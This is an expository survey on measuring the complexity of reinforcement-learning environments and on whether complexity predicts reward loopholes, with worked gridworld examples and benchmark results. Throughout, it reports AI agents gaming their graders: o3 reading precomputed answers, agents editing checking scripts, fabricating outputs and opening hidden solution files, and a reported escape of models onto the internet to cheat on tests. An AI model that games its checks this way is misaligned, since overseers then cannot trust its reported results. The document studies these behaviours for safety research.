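# Measuring how complex a reinforcement-learning environment is, and whether the measures predict reward loopholes

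## The question, the basic terms and an example environment

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. A designer chooses the reward to stand for a task, such as tidying a room or winning a race. Sometimes the agent finds a way to collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. A loophole is a feature of the environment that makes this possible.

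One of the best-known reward loopholes comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent that learned to play it. The researchers had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, timing its turns to hit them as they came back. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

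People in AI safety commonly expect more complex environments to have more loopholes, because they offer more ways to earn reward without doing the task. CoastRunners is a small closed game, whereas many current agents work with file systems, web browsers and networks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes OpenAI models that broke out onto the internet in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. One incident can't show that complexity was to blame. Testing the expectation requires measuring both complexity and loopholes and checking whether they rise together.

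### Where the hypothesis comes from

The argument that people usually cite comes from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and it is an analogy with software. Bugs become much more probable as a program grows more complex, and the same should hold, they reason, for workable hacks of a reward function. (The analogy is only as good as the link between a program's complexity and its bugs.)

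Their wording is narrower than the hypothesis that people take from it. In that passage, they write that the probability of a hack increases with "the complexity of the agent and its available strategies", and they don't mention the environment. A little earlier, they say they believe reward hacking will become more common "as agents and environments increase in complexity", but they offer no data for this. Their most direct claim about environments is that side effects, meaning unwanted changes to things the designer values and the reward does not register, are much more likely in a complex environment.

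A richer environment usually gives the agent more to do, and so more strategies. But a better planner can also reach more strategies in the same environment. An experiment that compares environments therefore has to hold the agent fixed, or effects of the agent's ability will be attributed to the environment.

Other writers give reasons why the environment itself might matter. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) argues that when a task has too many details for designers to consider them all, they are more likely to build in false assumptions without noticing. In one of its examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's physics allowed. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine-learning research, distinguishes agents that game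 a flawed training signal from agents that break constraints their developers thought the environment imposed. Complexity could plausibly contribute to both problems, since a larger environment has more details that the reward can leave out and more constraints that developers can get wrong.

The most formal version concerns agents with tools. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) proves that the share of an agent's work covered by evaluation falls towards zero as the number of tools grows. This is because aspects of quality multiply with the combinations of tools, while the cost of evaluation grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. One of the proof's five axioms is that aspects of quality interact combinatorially, so the fast growth is largely an assumption. Whether each new pair of tools really creates something worth checking is an empirical question.

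### The basic terms

Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning defines the standard terms in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The agent makes the decisions, and the environment is everything outside the agent, including a robot's own motors and sensors. At each time step the agent receives the environment's state (a description of its current condition), chooses an action, and one step later receives a reward and a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each possible action, in each state. One complete run is an episode, and the sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

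A Markov decision process is the mathematical form of this set-up. It consists of states, actions and a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s′ and reward r. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that still affects later states or rewards. A state variable is one fact about the state that can change separately from the others, such as the robot's position or whether a file exists. If a vase broke ten steps ago and that still matters, the state must include a variable for it.

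Sutton and Barto place the computation of the reward outside the agent because it defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. In a real system, though, a sensor or code computes the reward, and Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent with broad enough powers could tamper with it. The evaluation organisation METR found that language models did much the same on its tests. In one example from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. Its code searched the running program for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed, and returned that. The environment therefore has to include the grader, which is the code, tests or model that turns behaviour into a score.

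Two rewards need separate names. The proxy reward is the one the agent trains on or earns its score from. The true reward is what the designer wanted, as far as anyone can write it down. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the pair to give a formal definition. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

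J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the score and makes the outcome worse. In CoastRunners, π would be a policy that finishes the race and π′ the one that circles in the lagoon.

### A cleaning robot

A small invented environment can show how the complexity measures work. A robot (R) starts at the centre of a 5 by 5 grid whose four corners are dirty (D). Vases (V) stand at the middle of the top and bottom edges, and each breaks if the robot drives over it.

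```
D . V . D
. . . . .
. . R . .
. . . . .
D . V . D
```

There is also a door, which can be open or shut but never blocks the robot, and a camera that watches the corners. The robot has eight actions: four moves (up, down, left, right), wait, vacuum, toggle the door, and cover the camera. Vacuuming cleans the cell under the robot. The door and camera actions work from anywhere on the grid. The robot cannot repair a broken vase or uncover the camera.

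The proxy reward after each action is the number of corners that the camera does not show as dirty, so it is at most 4. The designer wants four clean corners and two unbroken vases.

Cleaning all four corners takes at least 20 actions. The robot needs 16 moves, 4 to reach each corner, and must vacuum once at each corner. Every 20-action route breaks at least one vase. Covering the camera takes one action. From then on the picture shows no dirt, and the robot earns the full 4 per step while all four corners stay dirty. Covering the camera on the first step earns 80 over the first 20 steps, compared with 34 for the fastest route that cleans all four corners.

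The ingredients of the example environment appeared in earlier work. Amodei and colleagues imagined an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no messes and closes its eyes, and they used a vase in the robot's path to illustrate side effects. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a world in which an agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered. One cell holds a bucket, and an agent standing there with the bucket over its head sees every plant as watered. The paper pairs each visible reward with a performance function, hidden from the agent, that scores how well the agent does what the designers wanted. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits the tomato world and several of the other gridworlds for agents built on language models.

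A trained agent did learn to hide dirt in an environment much like the cleaning example. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a 5 by 5 grid with four dirty cells and a disposal bin. The agent could carry dirt to the bin or throw a rug over it, and a simple sensor counted the cells that did not appear dirty. After 500 training episodes, the agent covered two cells and delivered no dirt to the bin, earning a proxy reward of 23 out of a possible 24 and a true reward of 0. The true reward is the more telling figure, because a robot that never moved would already get a proxy reward of 20. The training used only one fixed layout.

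Leike and colleagues use worlds this small because the agent has little to learn and few other factors can confuse the result. They also treat such worlds as a minimal check, because an algorithm that misbehaves on a grid is unlikely to behave well somewhere harder. Passing the check doesn't show that an algorithm will behave well in harder environments.

### What one could measure, and why a good description may predict badly

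The practical candidates for a measure of complexity are these:

- State and action counts give the number of distinct situations the environment can be in and the number of basic actions open to the agent.
- The number of unconstrained variables is the number of state variables, such as the position of the door, whose value does not affect the proxy reward.
- Causal depth is the number of cause-and-effect links between an action and the reward it produces.
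- An affordance count covers the things an agent can bring about in a given state, whatever sequence of basic actions it takes.
- Tool and permission counts apply mainly to software agents, where a tool might be a web browser and a permission is the right to perform one operation on one resource, such as writing to a given folder.

Testing the hypothesis calls for a single number for complexity, so that researchers can build a series of environments that differ in complexity and little else, run the same agent in each, and see whether loopholes increase along the series. Labels like "realistic" are inadequate because two people may rank the same environments differently, and a realistic environment tends to differ from a toy one in many ways at once. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives an example of a usable scale, though for difficulty rather than complexity. It varies the number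 of disks in the Tower of Hanoi, the number of initial shuffles in a sliding-tile puzzle, and the number of guesses allowed in Wordle, with five settings for each game.

A number can measure an environment's complexity and still be of little use for predicting loopholes. Enlarging the cleaning robot's grid to 50 by 50 adds many more states and makes cleaning take far longer, but it creates no new loophole. If the grid stays small and the camera is put behind glass so that the robot can't cover it, the robot loses only one of its eight actions, but that action was the shortcut that made cleaning pointless.

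In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, but not the kitchen, is unhackable because no choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward than another choice. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, but lower on the true reward. The rooms and the robot's eight policies are the same in both cases, so any count that leaves out the reward must give both the same value.

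Evidence from language models suggests that small details of an environment can matter a great deal. METR found o3 hacking in 0.7 percent of runs on one suite of tasks, HCAST, and more than 43 times as often on another, RE-Bench. It says this may be because the model could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench. Read access to one file would add only one to a count of permissions. METR also notes that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that the software around the model was different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

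Another mistake is to confuse how many loopholes an environment has with how often agents use them. Skalse and colleagues conclude in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and they call for extensive empirical work on what makes hacking occur. An agent's exploit rate, the share of runs in which it uses a loophole, can rise while the number of loopholes stays the same. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared standard tasks with harder variants that needed more steps, held more data or had tighter budgets, but offered the same exploits. On the harder variants, the exploit rate rose from 0 to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.6 to 3.4 percent for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, hacking also rose with difficulty for most models and games, although the same two kinds of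 planted loophole were available throughout.

A measure that tracks the length of the honest solution would have looked like a good predictor in both experiments, even though neither experiment added any loopholes. Anyone testing such a measure has to record the number of loopholes and the exploit rate separately.

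## Deciding what counts as a loophole and estimating how many there are

People conflate four outcomes when they call an environment "hackable": the number of distinct loopholes, the exploit rate, the hackable share (the share of tasks in a collection that have at least one working loophole), and the true reward lost (how much worse the result is for the designer when an agent uses a loophole). The cleaning robot example shows how widely the four can differ.

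The robot can cover the camera from any of the 25 cells, at any step, and take any actions afterwards. A huge number of policies therefore exploit the camera, but they all depend on one feature of the environment, so the room has one distinct loophole. Suppose someone builds ten such rooms and puts the camera behind glass in seven of them. The hackable share is 30 percent. Adding five more loopholes to each of the other three rooms would not change that share, because a task counts once however many loopholes it has. The exploit rate also depends on the agent. In the same room, an agent that covers the camera in 12 of 20 runs has an exploit rate of 60 percent, while an agent that never tries that action has a rate of zero.

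Measuring the true reward lost requires a scale. Suppose the designer awards one point at the end of an episode for each clean corner and each unbroken vase, for a maximum of 6. A careful robot can earn all 6 points in 22 actions by steering round the vase in its way, which takes two more actions than the fastest route. A robot that covers the camera and then waits finishes with 2 points, one for each vase, so the loophole reduces the true reward by 4. But a robot could also cover the camera and then clean carefully. That run would count towards the exploit rate without reducing the true reward.

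Real agents can also produce runs that are both correct and exploitative, so the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* scores correctness and exploitation separately. In one of its examples, o3 had to extract identifiers from a large log but instead copied them from a metadata file that belonged to the grader. The run passed because the answers were right, but the monitoring software logged an exploit.

The hypothesis that complex environments have more loopholes is about the number of distinct loopholes. The hackable share, meaning the share of tasks with at least one loophole, is a coarser substitute, and it stops being informative once almost every task has one. Exploit rates and lost reward matter to anyone who deploys an agent, but they depend on the agent as well as the environment.

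### When two exploits use the same loophole

Counting loopholes requires a rule for deciding when two exploits use the same one. A workable rule is that two exploits use the same loophole if the smallest change that stops one also stops the other. For example, covering the camera from the centre and covering it from a corner use the same loophole, because a pane of glass stops both. The rule specifies the smallest change because a large enough one, such as replacing the whole reward, would stop every exploit and make them all count as one loophole. The change must also leave the robot able to do the task honestly, which rules out unplugging it.

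Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) used repairs this way in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. Their benchmark, SocioHack, has 72 simulated sets of rules. For 32 of them, the researchers took real rules that had been amended to close loopholes, removed the amendments, and had a language model propose strategies for scoring well under the old rules. A strategy counted as rediscovering a loophole if it exploited the weakness that one of the removed amendments had closed.

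Two annotators judged whether the strategy matched the amendment in each of 100 pairs, and they agreed on 83. A third annotator settled the other 17. The judgments of the language model used in the main experiments agreed with the final human verdicts on 93 of the 100 pairs.

One exploit can also depend on several loopholes. In SocioHack's airline ticket environment, a single strategy matched nine of the ten amendments because it combined many separate ways of paying less than the airline intended. This strategy counts once if we count exploits, but nine times if we count amendments.

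Comparing the wording of exploits is quicker but cruder. For some of their measures, Liu and colleagues discard any strategy worded too similarly to an earlier one. This removes close rephrasings, but it can still count the same gap twice if the descriptions use different words. In a long run on pharmaceutical patents, they counted 64 unique loopholes. They also report that strategies in that run kept the same underlying exploit and adapted to the wording of each new rule, so there are probably fewer than 64 separate gaps to repair.

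### Borderline cases

The vases in the robot's room are a borderline case. Over the first 20 steps, the fastest route earns a proxy reward of 34, and the best route that spares both vases earns 31, so the robot gains 3 by doing something the designer doesn't want. If the task is only cleaning, this is a side effect and not a loophole, because the corners do end up clean. If the task also includes sparing the vases, the room has two loopholes instead of one. Either definition works as long as the experimenter chooses it before counting and applies it to every environment.

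Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, give unusually explicit rules for such cases. Their benchmark has 26 long engineering tasks, and 14 models attempted each task eight times, for 2,912 runs in all. The rules are these:

- A run counts as an exploit attempt only if the agent acted, and its commands show that it was pursuing the score without doing the intended engineering.
- The agent's stated reasoning can support a finding, but auditors don't require it, because models reveal very different amounts of their reasoning.
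- Attempts that failed, and attempts that the agent later reversed, still count.
- Reusing public methods and code does not count. Ambiguous specification gaming and false claims of success go on a separate list.

Language models read every run, and people checked each counted finding by hand. The researchers found attempts in 38 runs, or 1.3 percent. Ten of these were less clear-cut than the rest. In those ten, the agents had to write a general converter for technical drawings, but their programs returned stored copies of worked examples. Without them, the rate is 1.0 percent. The researchers also list 11 borderline cases that they did not count, such as measuring progress with an edited copy of a checking script. Including these cases would raise the rate to at most 1.7 percent.

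The choice of rule also affects which model looks worst. If the ten runs with stored examples count, Gemini 4 Argon has the most attempts, with 11. If they don't, Beam 1.0 has the most, with 9 to Argon's 8. Cole and colleagues publish the disputed cases, so readers can recount the attempts under a different rule.

A count of loopholes should include only those shown to raise the proxy reward. Failed attempts belong in a measure of what agents try, but they are not evidence of a working loophole. In OWE-Bench, some agents edited the checking code in their own workspace, which achieved nothing because the grader ran a separate clean copy. Only eight of the 38 attempts earned any score.

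### Planting known loopholes

An experimenter who plants loopholes knows how many there are and can detect their use automatically. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* plants them in the text games of a benchmark called Hack-Verifiable TextArena. The agent gets a small simulated file system with each game. In 13 single-player games, a hidden file holds the solution, and in 5 of those the agent can also read the game's source code, which contains a bug it can exploit. In 8 two-player games, one file reveals the opponent's instructions and another lets the agent insert text into what the opponent reads. The software flags the run when the agent opens a hidden file or uses the bug, so no person or model has to judge it.

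The benchmark's hack rate is the share of trajectories in which the agent triggers at least one planted loophole. A trajectory can contain several games in a row, and the agent remembers the earlier ones. Longer trajectories give the agent more chances to trigger a loophole, so rates from one-game and three-game trajectories aren't comparable.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applies the method to 89 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench, a widely used test of coding agents. A script adds a folder with the task's reference solution and tests, and monitors record any access to those files. The monitors miss every exploit that doesn't touch the folder, so the researchers call their method "sound but not complete" and treat all their rates as lower bounds.

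The monitors also record that an agent opened a file, but not why. The folder's readme describes what the solutions and tests are for but doesn't forbid opening them. In one run with no added warning, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the task without it. That run counts the same as one in which an agent copies the solution and doesn't disclose it.

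A more basic limit of planting loopholes is that the experimenter chooses how many there are, so the method can't show whether complexity creates them. If a large environment and a small one each receive two planted loopholes, the experiment can't show which would have had more by accident. Planting can still be used to test whether agents find a given loophole more or less often as the environment around it grows.

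One experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* suggests that agents may find a loophole less often in a more complex environment. The researchers hid a file containing the solution to the word game Wordle at six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the prompt told the agent where the file was. Later levels put it in deeper folders among more decoys, and the hardest also encrypted it. The later levels were therefore more complex by a simple count of files and folders, but the hack rate fell steadily. Two of the five models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, used the file every time when the prompt gave its location and never at any other level.

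Researchers can also use planted loopholes to estimate how many accidental ones there are. If auditors find 8 of 10 planted loopholes and 12 accidental ones, they appear to find 80 percent of the loopholes, which suggests about 15 accidental ones in total. The estimate is too low if the planted loopholes are easier to find than the accidental ones.

### Telling agents to look for loopholes

Researchers can instruct agents to search for loopholes that designers left by accident. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, did this with 1,860 command-line tasks from five public collections. They added an instruction to each task telling the agent to look for ways to pass the automatic checks without solving the task as intended. They ran over 40,000 trials, more than 20 per task on average, and saw at least one hack in 395 tasks. They then ran more trials on those 395 tasks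 and confirmed 331 of them, using automatic classification and manual spot checks.

The confirmed hackable share is 17.8 percent. Stopping after the first stage would have given 21.2 percent. The confirmed share ranged across collections from 12.9 percent (9 of 70 tasks) to 24.0 percent (48 of 200). The confirmed shares are probably too low, because a task counts as clean whenever the agents fail to break it within their allotted trials.

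The number of distinct loopholes is harder to get from this work. The dataset holds 3,632 successful hacks, about 11 per task, but many may exploit the same loophole. Bercovich and colleagues sort the hacks into 11 categories. The largest, with 2,243 hacks, covers solutions that pass the tests without implementing any real logic. The next, with 1,071, covers fabricated outputs. One hack can belong to several categories, so the category totals add up to 6,447. Counting loopholes would require grouping each task's hacks by the fix that stops them.

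The results of an instructed search also depend on whether the agent follows the instruction to look for a shortcut. In the second stage, where every task had a working loophole, Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked the task in 69 percent of its attempts and solved it honestly in 2 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 hacked the task in 45 percent and solved it honestly in 42 percent. A team that relied on a single model could therefore wrongly conclude that an environment has no loophole because the model solved the task honestly.

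### Why the exploit rate cannot stand in for the count

Running agents normally and recording how often they exploit loopholes is simpler than searching for every loophole. But this rate can rise while the loopholes stay the same, as the two experiments with harder tasks showed.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, each of five models played each game only ten times at each difficulty level. Ten runs give a noisy hacking rate, so the general rise in hacking with difficulty is better evidence than any single rate. Roth and colleagues also found that agents hacked more on Terminal Bench tasks that took longer to solve honestly.

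The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found the pattern in more models. It has four families of tasks, such as processing data and searching logs, with six steps in each. Agents work in a sandbox without network access, and fixed rules sort their logged actions into six categories of exploit, including leaked answers, tampering and skipped steps. An honest solution took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard variants and 23 on the hard ones. The exploit rate was higher on the hard variants for all 13 models. For o3 it rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. (The small increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is not statistically significant alone, but the pattern across the 13 models is.)

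The paper's claim that the hard variants offer the same exploits is difficult to confirm because those variants also include more decoys and more hidden checks, which might open some shortcuts and close others. The loopholes planted in the text games are cleaner evidence on this point.

Training can affect the exploit rate more than difficulty does. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and the same initial training, but DeepSeek then relied much more heavily on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero. On identical tasks in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6 percent and R1-Zero had one of 13.9 percent. The exploit rate therefore can't be used as a count of an environment's loopholes, since it differed by a factor of 23 between two models in the same environment.

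Prompts also have large effects. On Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, where every task had the same two planted loopholes, rates ranged from 0 to 59.8 percent depending on the model and the prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5 percent of runs with the original prompt, and in none with a prompt that prohibited accessing files with solutions or tests.

Agents may also rarely exploit loopholes, even in an environment that has many. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed checker. The group wanted agents to learn to hack so that it could study how the behaviour emerges, and it tried many variations of reinforcement learning, mainly on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look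 for hacks.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested the models on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 percent of cases, and Qwen fewer than 5 percent.

In its early measurements, the group tracked hacking as the gap between the reward from a flawed checker and the reward from a secure one. Part of the gap came from programs that were genuine attempts at the task but had bugs the flawed checker missed. Proxy and true reward can therefore differ without any exploit.

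### How the count depends on the searcher

A deliberate search removes some of these problems, but its result still depends on who or what is searching. Liu and colleagues compared several search methods, giving each 60 attempts per environment. In each attempt, a language model writes a strategy, and a second model simulates the consequences and scores them. In the reinforcement-learning version, training updates the first model after each round, and a new rule bans each successful exploit so that the search has to find different ones. An iterative prompting baseline also shows the model a growing list of bans but never retrains it.

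On the 32 sets of real rules, reinforcement learning rediscovered 61.25 percent of the known loopholes and iterative prompting rediscovered 42.81 percent. A team that used prompting would have counted about 30 percent fewer known loopholes in the same environments.

The researchers also tested 20 synthetic environments with planted loopholes and 20 fictional ones, which move the synthetic rules into invented worlds. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

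| Search method | Real rules | Synthetic | Fictional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| One large batch of attempts | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |

Reinforcement learning has no clear lead on the planted loopholes. The search method also changes which group looks easiest to exploit. Reinforcement learning found the largest share of loopholes in the real rules, while the other three methods found the largest share in the fictional ones. A fair comparison of environments requires using the same searcher everywhere, but the ranking could still be an artefact of that searcher. A second, quite different searcher would help to check this.

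The number of loopholes found can depend on how the search is run. In three of the real-rule environments, Liu and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The share of known loopholes found averaged 57 percent at the lowest temperature and 80 percent at the highest. The researchers also ran five environments for 100 rounds instead of 10, and the count of exploits kept rising to the end, though some were probably earlier exploits in new words.

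### Estimating how many loopholes nobody has found

The overlap between two searches gives an estimate of how much both missed. This method, called capture-recapture, is often used to count wild animals. Researchers catch, mark and release some animals, then catch a second sample and check what share is marked. The method also works for other unknown totals. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) includes a task in which AI agents must use the overlap between sources to estimate how many unique documents a collection holds.

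Suppose one team of auditors finds 12 loopholes in an environment. Another team, working separately, finds 10, of which 6 are also on the first team's list. The second team has found 6 of the first team's 12, so it seems to find about half of the loopholes that exist. Its 10 finds should then be about half of the total. With n₁ and n₂ for the numbers that the teams find and m for the number in common, the estimated total is

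N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the teams have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different loopholes, which leaves about 4 that neither has seen.

With numbers this small the estimate is rough. Its standard error is about 3, so any total from 16, the number already found, to about 25 is plausible. It also depends heavily on the rule for deciding when two finds are the same loophole:

| Loopholes in common | Estimated total | Found by at least one team | Estimated unseen |
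| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 6 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 7 | about 17 | 15 | about 2 |

A single disputed match can therefore nearly double or halve the estimated number of unseen loopholes. The SocioHack annotators disagreed on 17 of 100 pairs, so disputes are likely.

The formula rests on four assumptions:

- The set of loopholes stays the same, so nobody repairs the environment between the two audits.
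- Every find is a real loophole, and the teams match their lists correctly.
- The teams work independently, so that a find by one team makes a find by the other neither more nor less likely.
- All loopholes are equally easy to find.

Loopholes are rarely equally easy to find, and this makes the estimate too low. Suppose an environment has 20 loopholes. Every team finds the 10 obvious ones, and each team has a one-in-ten chance of finding each of the 10 obscure ones. A team then finds 11 on average, and two teams have about 10 in common. The formula gives 11 × 11 / 10, or about 12 loopholes instead of 20.

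Similar auditors make this worse because they tend to find and miss the same things. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model looked for 24 flaws that researchers had planted in medical prediction models. It found the same 23 in three separate runs. If two of those runs are treated as independent audits, the formula estimates a total of 23 × 23 / 23 = 23 flaws, which leaves out the one that every run missed.

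Using several models can uncover defects that a single model would miss. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when models from OpenAI, Google and xAI searched for the same planted defects, each company's model missed different ones, but together they found them all. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) also reports that models had complementary strengths when searching for 12 confirmed defects in a benchmark of scientific tasks.

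However, using very different auditors can make the estimate too high. If one team is good at reading grader code and the other at exploring the simulated world, their lists will overlap less than those of two independent teams, and a smaller overlap raises the estimate. There are still at least 16 loopholes, because the teams have demonstrated that many.

Auditors will probably miss a larger fraction of loopholes in complex environments, where obscure loopholes are easier to overlook. This would hide part of any real link between complexity and loopholes, whereas comparisons between environments would still be valid if auditors missed the same fraction everywhere. Planting a few obscure loopholes in every environment before the audit would show whether auditors miss more of them as complexity increases.

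## How to count states and actions

The simplest candidate measures of complexity are the number of states and the number of actions. Two careful people can get very different counts for the same environment, because each must decide which differences make two states, or two actions, distinct.

### The procedure, worked on the cleaning robot

Counting states takes four steps:

1. List the state variables, including any that belong to the grader.
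2. Write down how many values each one can take, and multiply.
3. Remove the combinations that cannot occur.
4. Decide which of the remaining differences matter, and merge states that differ only in ways that don't.

The robot can be in 25 positions. Each of the four corners is clean or dirty, which gives 16 dirt patterns, and each of the two vases is whole or broken, which gives 4 more patterns. The door is open or shut and the camera is covered or uncovered. The product is

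25 × 16 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 6,400.

Some of these combinations cannot occur. A vase breaks when the robot drives over it, so the robot never stands on an unbroken vase. Each vase rules out 16 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 128 combinations, so the two vases rule out 256 and leave 6,144. The robot can reach all 6,144 if the episode is long enough.

This correction is larger in Gymnasium's *Taxi*, a standard practice environment in which a taxi on a 5 by 5 grid takes a passenger to one of four places. The taxi has 25 possible positions, the passenger has 5 (including inside the taxi) and there are 4 destinations, which gives 500 states. Only 400 of these can occur during an episode, because the episode normally ends once the passenger reaches the destination. Four more can occur right after a successful trip. The defensible sizes for this environment are therefore 400, 404 and 500.

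In larger environments a program has to find the reachable states by search. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, did this for 155 environments taken from Atari games and two other collections. Their program starts from the initial state, tries every action in every state it finds, and continues until nothing new turns up. The smallest environment, an empty 5 by 5 room from the MiniGrid collection, has 37 states. (That matches 9 open cells inside the outer wall, times 4 directions the agent can face, plus one end state.)

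The search also shows how much the count depends on episode length. The Atari game Pong has 255 states within 20 steps and 34.6 million within 100, with the same six actions throughout. These figures also depend on step length, which here is 30 frames, or about half a second of play. The cleaning robot's count also depends on episode length. Cleaning every corner without breaking a vase takes 22 actions, so in a 20-step episode the robot can't reach any of the 92 states with four clean corners and two whole vases, and it misses some other states too.

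The last step, deciding which differences matter, requires judgement. Nothing in the room depends on the door, so one experimenter might drop it and report 3,072 states. Another might keep it because the robot can change it.

### The dimension of the set of policies

State and action counts combine into one number, the dimension of the set of policies. A policy's action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others, and each state leaves |A| − 1 free choices, where |A| is the number of actions. With |S| states, the robot's room has

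|S| × (|A| − 1) = 6,400 × 7 = 44,800

free choices, or 43,008 if we count only reachable states.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the same formula for the behaviour that policies produce. It describes a policy by its occupancy measure, a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Each entry records how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later steps counting for less. The table has |S| × |A| entries, but they can't all vary freely, because the total for each state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. This gives one equation per state, which leaves |S| × |A| − |S| free entries. In the paper's worked example, with two states and two actions, the table has four entries, two of them free.

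Multiplying each entry in the table by its reward and adding the results gives the policy's expected return. The dimension is therefore the number of independent ways behaviour can vary that could affect expected return under some reward. It adds little as a measure of complexity because, when the number of actions is fixed, it is proportional to the number of states and has all the weaknesses of that count.

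### How arbitrary the count is

Hanging a clock with 100 possible readings on the wall multiplies the number of states by 100, even if the clock has nothing to do with the robot or the reward. Using a pane of glass to stop the robot from covering the camera removes only one action, but it closes the reward loophole.

The reachable states also halve in that case, because the camera can never be covered. That might look like a sign that the count has picked up the loophole. But removing "toggle the door" changes every count by exactly the same amount and leaves the loophole open:

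| Version of the room | Reachable states | Actions | Policy dimension | Ways to fake a clean room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 6,144 | 8 | 43,008 | 1 |
| With the clock | 614,400 | 8 | 4,300,800 | 1 |
| Without "cover the camera" | 3,072 | 7 | 18,432 | 0 |
| Without "toggle the door" | 3,072 | 7 | 18,432 | 1 |

A principled way to remove the clock is to leave out variables that change by themselves and have no influence on the reward, like birds flying over someone finding their way along a forest trail. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) studies environments with d variables, where the agent can affect at most k and the rest are of this kind. If each variable has S values, the full count is S^d states, but the part that matters for the task has only S^k. With 20 ten-valued variables, 3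 of which the agent can affect, the full count is 10^20 and the reduced count is 1,000. The amount of data the paper's learning algorithm needs depends on the reduced count and grows only with the logarithm of d. An earlier paper, *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), proves that an optimal policy for the reduced problem is also optimal for the full one.

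The rule removes the clock but keeps the door, because the robot can toggle the door. The clock would also have to stay if the grader used it to time the robot.

### Continuous variables

Real positions, speeds and angles are continuous, so the experimenter has to divide them into steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that coarse steps lose important detail and fine ones create too many states. Suppose the cleaning robot's room is 5 metres square and the robot can stop anywhere. Cells one metre wide give the 6,400 combinations above, ten-centimetre cells give 640,000, and one-centimetre cells give 64 million.

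The coarse grid has risks too. A narrow robot might fit between a vase and the wall, but one-metre cells hide that route. Coarse actions caused a similar problem in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game levels with continuous controls. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) introduced a finer set of actions because agents could not solve some levels with the coarse set from earlier work. If coarse steps can remove the intended solution, they can presumably remove a loophole too.

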